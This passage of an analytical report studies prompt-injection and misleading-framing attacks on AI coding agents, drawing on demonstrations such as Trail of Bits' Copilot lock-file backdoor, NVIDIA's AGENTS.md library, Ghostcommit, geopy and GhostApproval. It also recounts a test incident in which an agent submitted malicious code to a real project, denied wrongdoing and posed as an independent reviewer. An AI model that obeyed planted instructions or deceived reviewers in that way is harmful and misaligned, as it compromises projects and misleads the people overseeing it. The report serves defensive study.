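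These refusals are encouraging, but the attacks were conspicuous because they called for vandalism, mass labelling or an approval unconnected to the code. A less conspicuous instruction file had worked against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the GitInject tests, which did not include Sonnet 4.6. The hackerbot-claw account also made only two documented attempts on each agent, and more attempts improve an attacker's odds. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 per cent chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

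### A human maintainer who turned down an AI agent

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get unsafe code past a human reviewer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

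In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project, myNetwork, which it had mistaken for part of the exercise. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent altered the code and denied any wrongdoing, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request without merging it.

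The agent also planted text for other AI systems. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), shows an issue containing instructions for coding agents and a fake bot message saying the pull request had been approved. AISI says the attempts failed and that it has found no resulting harm. It cautions that the behaviour occurred under unusual test conditions and that it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

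### What can be counted

By early October 2026, two published cases gave evidence that an outsider had steered an agent on someone else's project. One is Cline, where the agent's role is inferred. The other is the telemetry issue that Microsoft found, which led a patching agent to propose unsafe code. Agents refused four other attempts, at ambient-code and Datadog. None of these accounts describes an attacker tricking an AI reviewer into approving code that a live project then merged.

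Researchers' demonstrations should be counted separately from attacks. For example, Noma Security's GitLost, disclosed in July 2026, showed that issues could make GitHub's agents reveal private data. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports no confirmed use by attackers.

The true number of attacks could be much higher. The Cline issue was open for about five minutes, and Bargury found it only because an outside archive had kept a copy. At ambient-code, the workflow's settings hid the agent's reasoning from the build log, and Sharma could read it only because GitHub's job summary had preserved it. Cline learned that its token was still active when someone used it to publish a release. An attacker who had stolen the token and never used it might have escaped notice.

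Misleading framing is even harder to detect afterwards, because the only trace it leaves is an ordinary approval. A maintainer who later finds the flaw may assume it was an honest mistake.

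## GitHub Copilot and the issue report that led to a backdoor

The attackers in the Cline and hackerbot-claw cases mostly wanted credentials or control of a repository, but an outsider can also use an issue to make a patching agent write unsafe code. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published in August 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, describes such an attack on GitHub Copilot. Trail of Bits built the target, a small web application for choosing security vendors, so the test put no real project at risk.

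### What the maintainer saw and what Copilot received

The issue's page showed the maintainer a friendly request to translate the application into Spanish and French. The raw text also contained a long passage that GitHub does not display. Copilot received both when the maintainer assigned it the issue.

The hidden passage was written to look like extra requirements from the person in charge. It instructed Copilot to run a script from the internet, supposedly as a security precaution, and not to mention it. GitHub encloses an issue's title and description in labels before passing them to Copilot, but an outsider can type similar labels into the description, and Copilot cannot tell which are genuine. GitHub also runs Copilot behind a firewall that limits the sites it can contact. The firewall did not stop the script because the permitted sites included GitHub's file hosting, where anyone can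 publish.

Copilot opened a pull request that added the two languages with a suitable translation package. The script had also changed a download address in the project's lock file, which records the exact version of every package the project uses and where to get it. The new address led to an altered copy of a legitimate package. Once the maintainer merged the change and deployed the application, the attacker could send it commands through web requests. Trail of Bits used the backdoor to read a system file on a test machine.

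A human reader could easily miss this. Trail of Bits chose the translation request because adding a package normally changes the lock file. It argues that programmers rarely review lock files and even more rarely check each address in them. The malicious code was in the altered package, outside the diff. A maintainer who compared the pull request with the visible issue would have found the requested translations.

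Trail of Bits did not show the pull request to independent reviewers, and one demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate. An automated check that every address in the lock file belongs to the expected package registry would probably have exposed the backdoor.

### Is Copilot still vulnerable?

Trail of Bits' article includes no response from GitHub, and no public retest of the same attack has been found in 2026. The closest evidence is Guan's Comment and Control attack on Copilot, which also relied on hidden text in an issue. GitHub may have blocked the method Trail of Bits used to hide text, but in March 2026 it was still looking for ways to limit the general weakness.

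Accounts differ on whether text hidden in HTML comments reaches Copilot. Trail of Bits found that GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to the agent, so the firm used a different kind of markup. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, cite GitHub documentation that describes the same filter. Yet Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment, and Copilot followed them. GitHub may have changed the filter between the tests or applied it to only some of the routes by which text reaches Copilot.

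Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, 39 of them in issues. One attack resembles Trail of Bits' scenario. Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord, posts its users' feature requests as issues, and its owner has a coding agent implement them. One request for a new command contained hidden instructions for the agent to make the command also award the requester a million points, and to keep this secret during review. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent complied.

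They also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them, and no model carried out any once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. In issues, however, the census covered only HTML comments, so it would have missed Trail of Bits' issue. It also excluded malicious requests written in plain view.

### Malicious bug reports with nothing hidden

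Three research teams have tested bug reports in which the dangerous request is visible but looks like ordinary maintenance. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) used a language model to write 51 reports about five well-known Python projects, then gave them to SWE-agent, an open-source patching agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90 per cent) did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen of the 51 reports were meant only to waste maintainers' time and computing power. Of the 38 meant to make a project insecure, 33 (87 per cent) succeeded.

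Fourteen reports asked SWE-agent to undo an old security fix, and 13 of them worked. One concerned a function in the web framework Django that strips HTML tags from text. Django's developers had made the function reject certain malformed input that an attacker could use to slow a site down. The report claimed that this check broke legitimate pages and asked for its removal, and SWE-agent complied. The attack relied on misleading framing rather than on hijacking the agent.

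Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, required the patch to fix a real bug as well. Their method, SWExploit, keeps the bug description from a genuine report but adds fabricated technical evidence that leads the agent to include vulnerable code. A language model then revises the report up to ten times in response to what the agent writes. The researchers tested 12 combinations of agent and model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs.

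An attacker using SWExploit needs to see the agent's patches while refining a report. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, wrote reports that don't need to be tailored to the target in this way. They made five malicious versions of each of 150 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, 750 in all. Each version aimed at a different weakness, such as running an attacker's commands or writing files wherever the attacker chooses. They kept only reports that had already worked on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results apply to reports selected for effectiveness.

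| Experiment | Agents and models | How the researchers verified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Two security experts examined each patch | 33 of 38 reports aimed at security succeeded |
| Chen and colleagues | SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro; ExpeRepair with Claude 3.7 and 4 Sonnet | A code scanner flagged the fault, and other code called the faulty function; harmless trial attacks followed | 71 to 91 per cent of patches that fixed the bug were vulnerable; trial attacks worked on 10 to 73 per cent |
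| Trad and colleagues | mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R | Automated rules checked that the fault was present and connected to the repair; harmless trial attacks followed | 48.5 to 54 per cent of all attempts gave a patch that passed the tests and was vulnerable |

The percentages in the last two rows have different denominators. Chen and colleagues' highest figure, 91 per cent, comes from mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11 per cent of the bugs, so about 10 per cent of all reports produced a patch that both worked and was vulnerable. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 45 per cent of the bugs, and 87 per cent of those fixes were vulnerable, so about 39 per cent of all reports produced such a patch.

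Measured the same way, 74 to 83 per cent of the test-passing patches in Trad and colleagues' experiment were vulnerable. The two studies therefore agree closely that when an agent fixed the bug described in a malicious report, it usually added the vulnerability too. The figure from the trial attacks is lower partly because Chen and colleagues tried only a limited set of inputs on code that each agent had written differently. They treat it as a minimum.

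The results also depend on what counts as success. For comparison, Chen and colleagues adapted Przymus and colleagues' method to their own task and found that it succeeded in at most 7 per cent of patches. They counted a patch as a success only if it contained vulnerable code that the program calls, which may exclude some of the harm Przymus and colleagues counted, such as removing an old security check. SWExploit's success rate also fell, to between 19 and 26 per cent, when Trad and colleagues reran it on newer models. Chen and colleagues had found that the original reports transferred well between models, but Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct many of them, which may explain part of the drop.

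Trad and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models. It produced a working but vulnerable patch in 85.4 per cent of cases, so choosing a more capable model did not remove the problem. The researchers suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The test cannot establish this, since Opus received only the reports that had proved most effective.

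### Why the tests pass

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests for a patch show whether the reported bug is gone and whether previously tested behaviour still works. They don't show what the program does with inputs that nobody thought to try.

Suppose a web application lets visitors download reports from one folder. It receives file names encoded, so a space becomes "%20". The application rejects any name containing two dots in a row, which can lead out of the folder to private files, and opens the file if the name passes. A user correctly reports that "annual report.pdf" won't download, because the application looks for "annual%20report.pdf". The user suggests decoding the name just before opening the file.

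A patching agent makes that change and the download works. Every test passes, including an older one that checks that the application still refuses two dots. But if a visitor encodes the dots, the check finds none and accepts the name. The application then decodes the name and opens a private file. Nobody had tested encoded dots, because they were harmless before the patch. The agent could have fixed the bug safely by decoding the name before the check.

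Chen and colleagues express the same gap formally. Let T be the set of tests, each with an input x and an expected output y, and let P be the patched program. The patch passes if P(x) = y for every test in T. The attacker wants a harmful result from P(z), where z is an input that no test in T uses, and the passing condition places no limit on P(z). SWExploit uses this gap by getting the agent to put the vulnerable code on a branch that runs only when the attacker supplies a particular input, so the ordinary tests never reach it.

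Of the 38 patches in Przymus and colleagues' experiment that were meant to make a project insecure, 24 caused no new test failures, and three more caused no more failures than the project tolerates. Tests worked best against patches meant to undo an old security fix, stopping 7 of 14, perhaps because developers had added a test along with some of the fixes.

The malicious reports also did not make the agents noticeably worse at fixing bugs. A decline might have alerted a maintainer. In Trad and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Mini fixed 55.3 per cent of the bugs from the original reports and 63.5 per cent from the malicious ones. The researchers suspect that the added requirements also gave the model more guidance on the real repair. Even when nobody has misled them, agents also write wrong patches that pass the tests, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed.

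### What filters, scanners and AI reviewers caught

Filters built to detect prompt injection did poorly because these reports look like ordinary requests for code changes. Two versions of Meta's PromptGuard together flagged 3 of Przymus and colleagues' 51 reports, and Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none. OpenAI's o4-mini, given a short prompt asking whether a report looked suspicious, flagged 24 of them and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 real issues. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 12 of the malicious reports and wrongly flagged 34 real issues.

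Chen and colleagues tried to detect malicious reports by how unnatural their wording was, but this worked worse than guessing. Having a model rephrase each report before the agent received it lowered the share of vulnerable patches by only about two percentage points. Rephrasing keeps a report's meaning, which here included the harmful requirement.

Code scanners search the patch itself for known dangerous patterns. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, flagged none of Przymus and colleagues' 51 patches. Semgrep flagged 32 to 40 per cent of the successful attacks in Trad and colleagues' tests, and Bandit flagged 10 to 13 per cent. Semgrep did better when a patch used a function that programmers regard as risky than when the danger depended on the surrounding code.

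AI reviewers noticed more, but their warnings were not always prominent. Copilot's code review made a security-related comment on 30 of Przymus and colleagues' 51 patches. It showed that comment directly, as a high-confidence one, in only one case, and a person would still have had to recognise its importance. When Trad and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the bug report, the patch and the scanner's findings together, it classified 75.8 per cent of cases correctly, the best result of the four models they tried as judges.

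They then examined 600 cases in which the AI judges had missed an attack. In 359, the judge had accepted the vulnerable part as a normal repair or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent. A second AI agent can therefore repeat the first one's mistake by accepting the report's explanation without question.

Attackers spend less than defenders. Przymus and colleagues spent about $0.0003 to generate each report, while SWE-agent cost $0.87 on average to process one. Screening a report with o4-mini cost about $0.003, which they stress is roughly ten times the attacker's cost, though it is still tiny compared with the cost of running the agent. The time people spend on false alarms and on attacks that get past the filter is probably the greater expense.

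### Would a maintainer stop the attack?

The Copilot attack requires a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent and later merge the pull request. None of the three experiments tested these obstacles. The researchers passed their reports directly to the agents, and Chen and colleagues explicitly assume a project that merges automatically or has a careless reviewer. The success rates therefore measure how often agents write unsafe patches, not how often projects would adopt them.

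Having a person decide which issues to assign offers little protection when the dangerous text is invisible, but a careful reader has a better chance of catching visible text. Przymus and colleagues had an experienced developer and a security specialist read all their reports. Most seemed plausible at first but would not have survived closer inspection. A request to send a machine's secrets to an outside server, for example, should alarm anyone. Reports that asked for the removal of a security fix were harder to recognise as malicious. These readers were taking part in a security study, whereas a maintainer going through a long list of issues has less reason to be suspicious.

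Some projects, such as Kings_Herald and the copied documentation project in Microsoft's report, skip this decision altogether.

A reviewer who reads the whole diff may still catch the fault before merging. But in the experiments with visible text, the attacker often requests the dangerous code in the report, so checking that the patch matches the report does not help. The reviewer has to judge whether the request was safe. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the reviewer would have had to notice one address in a lock file.

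Studies by He and colleagues and by Raida and Hou showed that a pull request often has only one human reviewer or none. If the only reviewer also assigned the issue, the review is not an independent check on that decision, because someone who believed the report will probably expect the change it requested.

No one has measured how often maintainers would catch these patches in their normal work, and none of these studies documents a live project merging a backdoor that an agent wrote in response to an outsider's issue. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the laboratory figures as a forecast of real break-ins. It is strongest for projects where someone other than the person who assigned the issue reads the entire change, including generated files.

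## Dependencies and repository files that instruct the agent

A project can stop strangers from posting issues, but it can hardly avoid depending on packages that strangers wrote. Coding agents read, install and run these packages as they work. Isbarov and colleagues count code comments in third-party dependencies among the untrusted text that agents have to read. Researchers have shown several ways to place hostile material in a dependency, or in a project's own files, so that an agent encounters it while doing the user's task.

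These attacks exploit the authority that agents give to project guidance, especially to agent instruction files. A draft by the Apache Software Foundation describes AGENTS.md as the only place where a project can reliably tell an agent what it must not do. OpenAI's Codex can find an AGENTS.md file anywhere in its working environment and treats it as trusted, according to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Agents also consult README files, which have no such special status, to learn how to install, run and test a project.

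### A library that wrote new instructions for Codex

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a small Go program that prints a greeting. The program used a library, also written by the team, that appeared only to return the text it received. The team gave the project to Codex in an isolated environment without internet access and asked it to change "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI".

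While Codex was working, the build step ran the library, which checked whether it was running inside Codex. If it was, the library wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Otherwise it only returned the text, so a developer who tried it on an ordinary computer would have noticed nothing odd.

The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program and to leave the pause out of the pull request's title, description and commit messages. It also contained a claim that these instructions took priority over anything the user had asked for. Codex followed them and also added a code comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention the pause. This passed the attacker's instruction on to the agent that writes the summary for reviewers.

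The concealment works only on people who rely on that summary. Anyone who read the diff would have seen the pause and the strange comment next to it. But He and colleagues found that the code in many changes goes unread.

### What the agent adds to a compromised dependency

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This reply appears in an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page. According to the article, the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment, which partly supports OpenAI's conclusion. Malicious code there can read and change files without an agent's help. In the demonstration, the program also called the library every time it ran, so the library could have caused the five-minute pause on its own.

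An attacker gains more from manipulating a coding agent when the malicious package is not part of the finished product. Developers use many packages only for building or testing. A malicious one can harm the developer, but the product's users never run it. If the package can get a coding agent to write the attacker's change into the project's own source code, that change reaches users and remains after the project removes the package.

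A malicious build tool could also edit the source code directly, but a developer might then notice a change that nobody had requested. The agent instead includes the malicious change in a pull request that the developer expects, with a plausible description. The agent can also adapt the change to each project, which a widely used library's author could not easily do in advance. Codex had no internet access, so the library had no direct way to send anything out, but the environment is designed to let pull requests through.

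OpenAI is therefore right about how the attacker gets in, but in its reply it understates what the attacker can do next. One harmless delay in a toy program is little evidence for judging how much more the attacker could do. Codex might have refused a request to remove a permission check, for example.

The summary on NVIDIA's page recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions and monitoring AGENTS.md for unexpected changes. Pinning keeps out a later malicious release but does not protect against a package that was already malicious when the project adopted it. Monitoring addresses this attack more directly. Loading instruction files only from the project's accepted code would not help unless the agent also ignored instruction files that appear after it has started.

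Sometimes a dependency's own maintainer writes the hostile text, so no one has to compromise it. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, added an instruction for AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but that other agents did not. The institute does not say whether anyone lost work.

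### Ghostcommit: an instruction that waits until after the review

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic security team, published Ghostcommit, an attack that hides its instruction in an image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept.

The researchers also tried the attack without hiding it, in a pull request with a plain-text instruction to send out the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, the review agent of the coding tool Cursor, both flagged it as a high-severity problem before the merge, so they could recognise the attack when they could read it.

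For Ghostcommit, the researchers split the instruction between two files. An AGENTS.md file described a seemingly harmless convention that the agent should derive a build value from an image in the project's documentation. The image contained the instruction to leak secrets. This version got past both reviewers.

The attack takes effect only after the merge, when a developer gives a coding agent another task in the project. The agent loads AGENTS.md as usual, opens the image and finds the instruction there. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers' explanation: "Nobody looks at images."

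Ghostcommit combines misleading framing with hijacking. The attacker first deceives the review agents with text that looks harmless, then hijacks an agent that took no part in the review.

A reviewer that can interpret images would narrow the gap if it opened every image that an instruction file mentions. A simpler precaution is to require a maintainer to approve any outsider's change to an instruction file, along with the files it refers to. Few outside contributions need to change how a project's agents behave, so this should add little work.

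The delay also changes who is at risk. In the GitInject tests, a planted instruction file affected the workflow that reviewed the same pull request. With Ghostcommit, one mistaken approval exposes every developer who later uses a susceptible agent on the project while the files remain. The agent runs in a session that a trusted person started, possibly on a computer that holds that person's keys.

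### The same model in different tools

ASSET tested the second stage in several coding tools. Malwarebytes reports that a Claude Sonnet model followed the hidden instruction in Cursor and Google's Antigravity, but the same model refused in Claude Code. The model alone cannot explain this difference. The tools differ in their system prompts, how they present a file's contents to the model and how they check the actions it proposes. Any of these could have produced the refusals, and the comparison does not show which.

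The result supports Elad Meged's view that much of an agent's security depends on the harness. It also limits what a company can conclude from testing a model, because even if the model resists an attack in its maker's own tool, developers who use it through another company's tool may still be exposed. People working on the same project often use different tools, and Ghostcommit can succeed if just one of those tools follows its instructions.

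Claude Code obeyed malicious instruction files in some of the GitInject tests, so its refusals don't show that it resists planted guidance in general. The type of request may matter. In Ghostcommit, the request was to disclose secrets, which almost no build procedure requires, and an agent has less reason to refuse an instruction that fits its task.

### Asking an agent whether a library is safe

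Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute used this kind of fit against agents doing security work. In their demonstration, published on 8 July 2026, a user asks the agent to test a third-party library for security, which the makers of these tools encourage. The agent then runs the attacker's program on the user's machine.

Khlaaf and Milanov copied geopy, a Python library that looks up geographical locations, and added a few files. In a short passage in the README, they recommended a security script to contributors. The script mentioned well-known checking tools but also started a malicious program. Next to the program, they placed harmless source code that seemed to belong to it. Nothing in geopy itself used the program.

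They tested four versions of Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 as models, and one version of Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools ran with their standard configuration in a mode where an AI classifier decides which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. This mode is called auto-mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. The vendors present these modes as safer than turning approvals off.

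The agents explored the library, found the recommendation and inspected the script. They examined the program and its supposed source code, judged both safe and ran the script without asking the user. In some runs they started the program directly. Khlaaf and Milanov had designed the files for Sonnet 4.6, but the same files worked unchanged on the other models.

Some runs came close to detecting the attack. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match its source code. Either discovery should have made a security reviewer stop, but both models ran the program anyway, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

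The README gave advice that many honest projects give their contributors, and it contained no command addressed to an AI system. The agent followed the advice because it seemed to help with the task. This is closer to misleading framing than to hijacking, although the result was as serious. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the source code contained prompt injections, neither found any.

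Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success" but do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed. They warn that results can vary between runs and after vendors' updates. They attacked a local copy of geopy, so they did not show how an attacker would get the files into the real project. They point instead to recent compromises of open-source packages as evidence that this step is realistic. If a project updates its dependencies automatically and has an agent inspect each new release for malicious code, the inspection itself would trigger the attack.

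The demonstration fell outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Khlaaf and Milanov contacted the companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither their report nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* includes a reply from either company.

### Does this count against using AI for defence?

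The AI Now Institute advises against using AI agents for cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, because language models cannot reliably separate untrusted data from instructions and, in its view, no change to the model will fix that. It also expects little from human approval, because people who have to confirm many commands stop reading them carefully, and someone without security training would not recognise the warning signs in this attack.

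In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed about the weakness but rejected the conclusion. He blamed a design in which a single process reads untrusted material, runs commands and can access a sensitive environment, with only a classifier for protection. He recommended separating these powers and enforcing stronger controls while the agent runs.

The evidence fits Mahammadli's narrower diagnosis better. Khlaaf and Milanov showed that an agent can be persuaded to run a hostile program, but an agent that could only read the library could not have run it. Human analysts run suspicious programs on isolated machines, as Demir did in the myNetwork case.

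Khlaaf and Milanov reply that isolation can fail, and they cite two vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in Claude Code's sandbox, which is meant to confine the commands it runs. Their attack did not try to escape a sandbox. It shows that an attacker can get a program running inside one, which is a necessary first step, but not how often an escape would then succeed.

The institute's advice also covers agents that don't run programs but whose output informs security decisions. The geopy demonstration provides little support for that part of the advice, because the harm came from running a program. Studies in which planted text changed a reviewer's verdict are better evidence for it.

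Organisations can also turn the automatic modes off. PromptArmor sells security monitoring, and its *agentic auto review approves malware* explains how administrators can require a person's approval in Codex. A person then approves actions instead of the classifier, but this brings back the interruptions that the automatic mode was meant to prevent.

### A repository without the malicious command

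Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which collects reports of weaknesses in AI systems, published a related test two weeks before the AI Now demonstration. The repository in this test never contained the attacker's command. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who copies an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running.

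Claude Code installed the project's packages and tried to start the project. The program stopped with an error message that named a setup command, which the project's notes described as a normal first step. Claude Code ran the command to fix the error. This started a script that fetched a text record from the domain name system (DNS) and executed the text, giving the attacker an interactive connection to the machine with all the developer's permissions.

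Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner would catch the attack and no human reviewer would see it, which is true of the command but not of the script that fetched it. The script plainly ran text from an outside server, and a reviewer or scanner could treat that as dangerous without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report trying any scanners on the project. Their stronger evidence is that Claude Code, which could have read the script, ran the setup command as routine error recovery.

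### When a check could have caught the attack

In all four demonstrations, somebody could have examined suspicious material before any harm occurred, but the harmful step came later.

| Demonstration | What a reviewer could have examined | What happened later | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go library and Codex | The library's source code | The library wrote an instruction file while Codex was working | Look for code that writes agent instruction files |
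| Ghostcommit | AGENTS.md and an image | A coding agent followed the text in the image | Open the image |
| geopy copy | The README, the script and the compiled program | The agent ran the program during a security test | Compare the files with the official release |
| Setup script | The script and the setup notes | The script fetched a command and ran it | Reject scripts that run downloaded text |

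Each check is simple once the attack is known, but a project would need many of them, and a clean result may not last. In the 0DIN test, the attacker could change the command by editing the record on the outside server. A reviewer might run the script and see nothing harmful, then a developer who ran it the next day could lose control of the machine, with no change in the repository's history. NVIDIA's library raises a similar problem for testers because it behaves differently when Codex is present.

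Tools therefore also need a check just before the agent acts. Hall and Engelbrecht propose that an agent show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and whatever those scripts download. The tool would have to run exactly the text it displayed, because a second download could return something different. The user would also have to understand that text, so the AI Now Institute's doubts about human approval apply too. Limits on what the agent's process can access don't depend on the user understanding the text.

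### Who decided to trust the files

Vendors and researchers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the user has decided. One example is a weakness that the security company Wiz disclosed in July 2026 and calls GhostApproval. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code in AI Coding* (2026), a README contained an instruction for the agent to add a line to what appeared to be a settings file. The file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer, such as the list of keys that allow remote login.

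Wiz found the weakness in six coding tools. Claude Code identified the true destination in its reasoning, but its approval dialog showed the developer only the harmless file's name. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their tools. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it when Wiz published.

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario was "outside our threat model", because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. It added that Claude Code had begun warning about such links in early February, before Wiz's report. The developer's approval is weak support for Anthropic's position if the developer saw the wrong file name. The decision to trust the folder supports it better, at least for a developer's own project, where the files come from colleagues.

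The argument that the user has already chosen to trust the code is much weaker when the user asks for a security check, because someone who asks an agent whether a library is safe has not yet decided to trust it. Khlaaf and Milanov also say that their README attack would not require the user to accept Claude Code's warning about trusting a folder.

Trusting a folder can mean letting the agent read its files, follow the guidance in them or run the programs they contain. A security check only requires reading the files. Khlaaf and Milanov found that their attack also worked when they put the text in the CLAUDE.md file of the library being checked, or in the equivalent file for Codex. They suspect that the tools treat such files leniently even when they come from an untrusted source. A tool could avoid this by taking guidance only from the user's own project and inspecting the library's instruction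 files like any others.

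## Persuading AI reviewers to accept old vulnerabilities again

Alexopoulos and colleagues simulated an attacker who reverses old security fixes, and tested whether a persuasive explanation can get these changes past AI reviewers. They first measured how much a reassuring statement changes a model's judgement of a file. They then submitted changes that reintroduced 33 old vulnerabilities to two review agents that real projects use. Both experiments tested misleading framing rather than hijacking.

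### Telling a model that the code is safe

The first experiment used 497 files from open-source projects. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability, and 250 were versions in which the developers had fixed one. The flaws were common types, such as failing to escape user input or reading past the end of a block of memory.

Six models judged every file under five versions of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. One version was neutral, two suggested that the file contained a vulnerability, and two suggested that it was secure. Each pair had a weak and a strong version, and the strong one named the type of vulnerability. The table shows the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable.

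| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, strong claim of security | Fixed files, neutral prompt | Fixed files, strong claim of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
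| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The strong claim of security stopped GPT-4o-mini from detecting almost any vulnerabilities but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.5. The weak claim lowered detection rates by less than two percentage points in four of the models, but cut GPT-4o-mini's to 74.1 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to 14.6 per cent. Suggesting that a vulnerability was present usually changed little, since most models already flagged nearly every file.

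### What the alarms were about

The models had high detection rates under the neutral prompt, but five of the six also flagged at least 88 per cent of the fixed files, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged the same share of both groups. A high detection rate is of little use on its own, because a model that flagged every file would detect every vulnerability without showing which files needed fixing.

Some alarms on fixed files were justified, because a file can contain a second, unrelated flaw. The researchers examined 240 of these alarms and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs. The share was 57.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, which in one case found a memory error in an image library that the developers later fixed. False alarms most often occurred because the model overlooked a check in the code or misstated what the code does.

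The researchers also read the explanation for every alarm on a vulnerable file. With the neutral prompt, 46 per cent of Opus 4.5's explanations were about something other than the known vulnerability. The figure was higher for the other models, reaching 71 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Multiplying the published percentages makes the two newest models look better. Opus 4.5 correctly explained about 52 per cent of the known vulnerabilities with the neutral prompt and about 55 per cent when the prompt claimed the file was secure. Sonnet 4.5's share rose from about 41 to 44 per cent. On balance, then, the alarms these two models dropped were wrong. GPT-4o-mini dropped nearly all its alarms, right and wrong, and correctly explained only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities.

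The improvement may have occurred because a prompt that denies a particular type of flaw tells the model which type to look for. An attacker would have no reason to give that hint. The models also saw single files rather than proposed changes, and the false claim was in the prompt, which an outsider does not control. The second experiment put the claims where an outsider can write them.

### Old vulnerabilities in real review pipelines

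Alexopoulos and colleagues selected ten projects that used Claude Code for reviews and ten that used CodeRabbit, with between 314 and 71,100 GitHub stars each. They took 17 fixed vulnerabilities from the Claude Code projects and 16 from the CodeRabbit projects, covering 24 types of weakness, and reversed each fix. Where the code had changed too much since the fix, a coding agent restored the old behaviour and two of the researchers checked the result.

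Two researchers labelled each review independently and used the stricter label when they disagreed. They counted a review as an approval only if it recommended merging and raised no more than minor concerns.

For comparison, the researchers first submitted each change with a description that only named the changed files. Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The vulnerability that Claude Code accepted affects only a configuration that the project advises against. CodeRabbit's three approvals came from a bug in CodeRabbit itself, which the researchers reported to the company without publishing the details. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes every time.

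Both agents could therefore usually recognise a dangerous change when nobody argued for it. They also had the project's history, including the fix that the change reversed.

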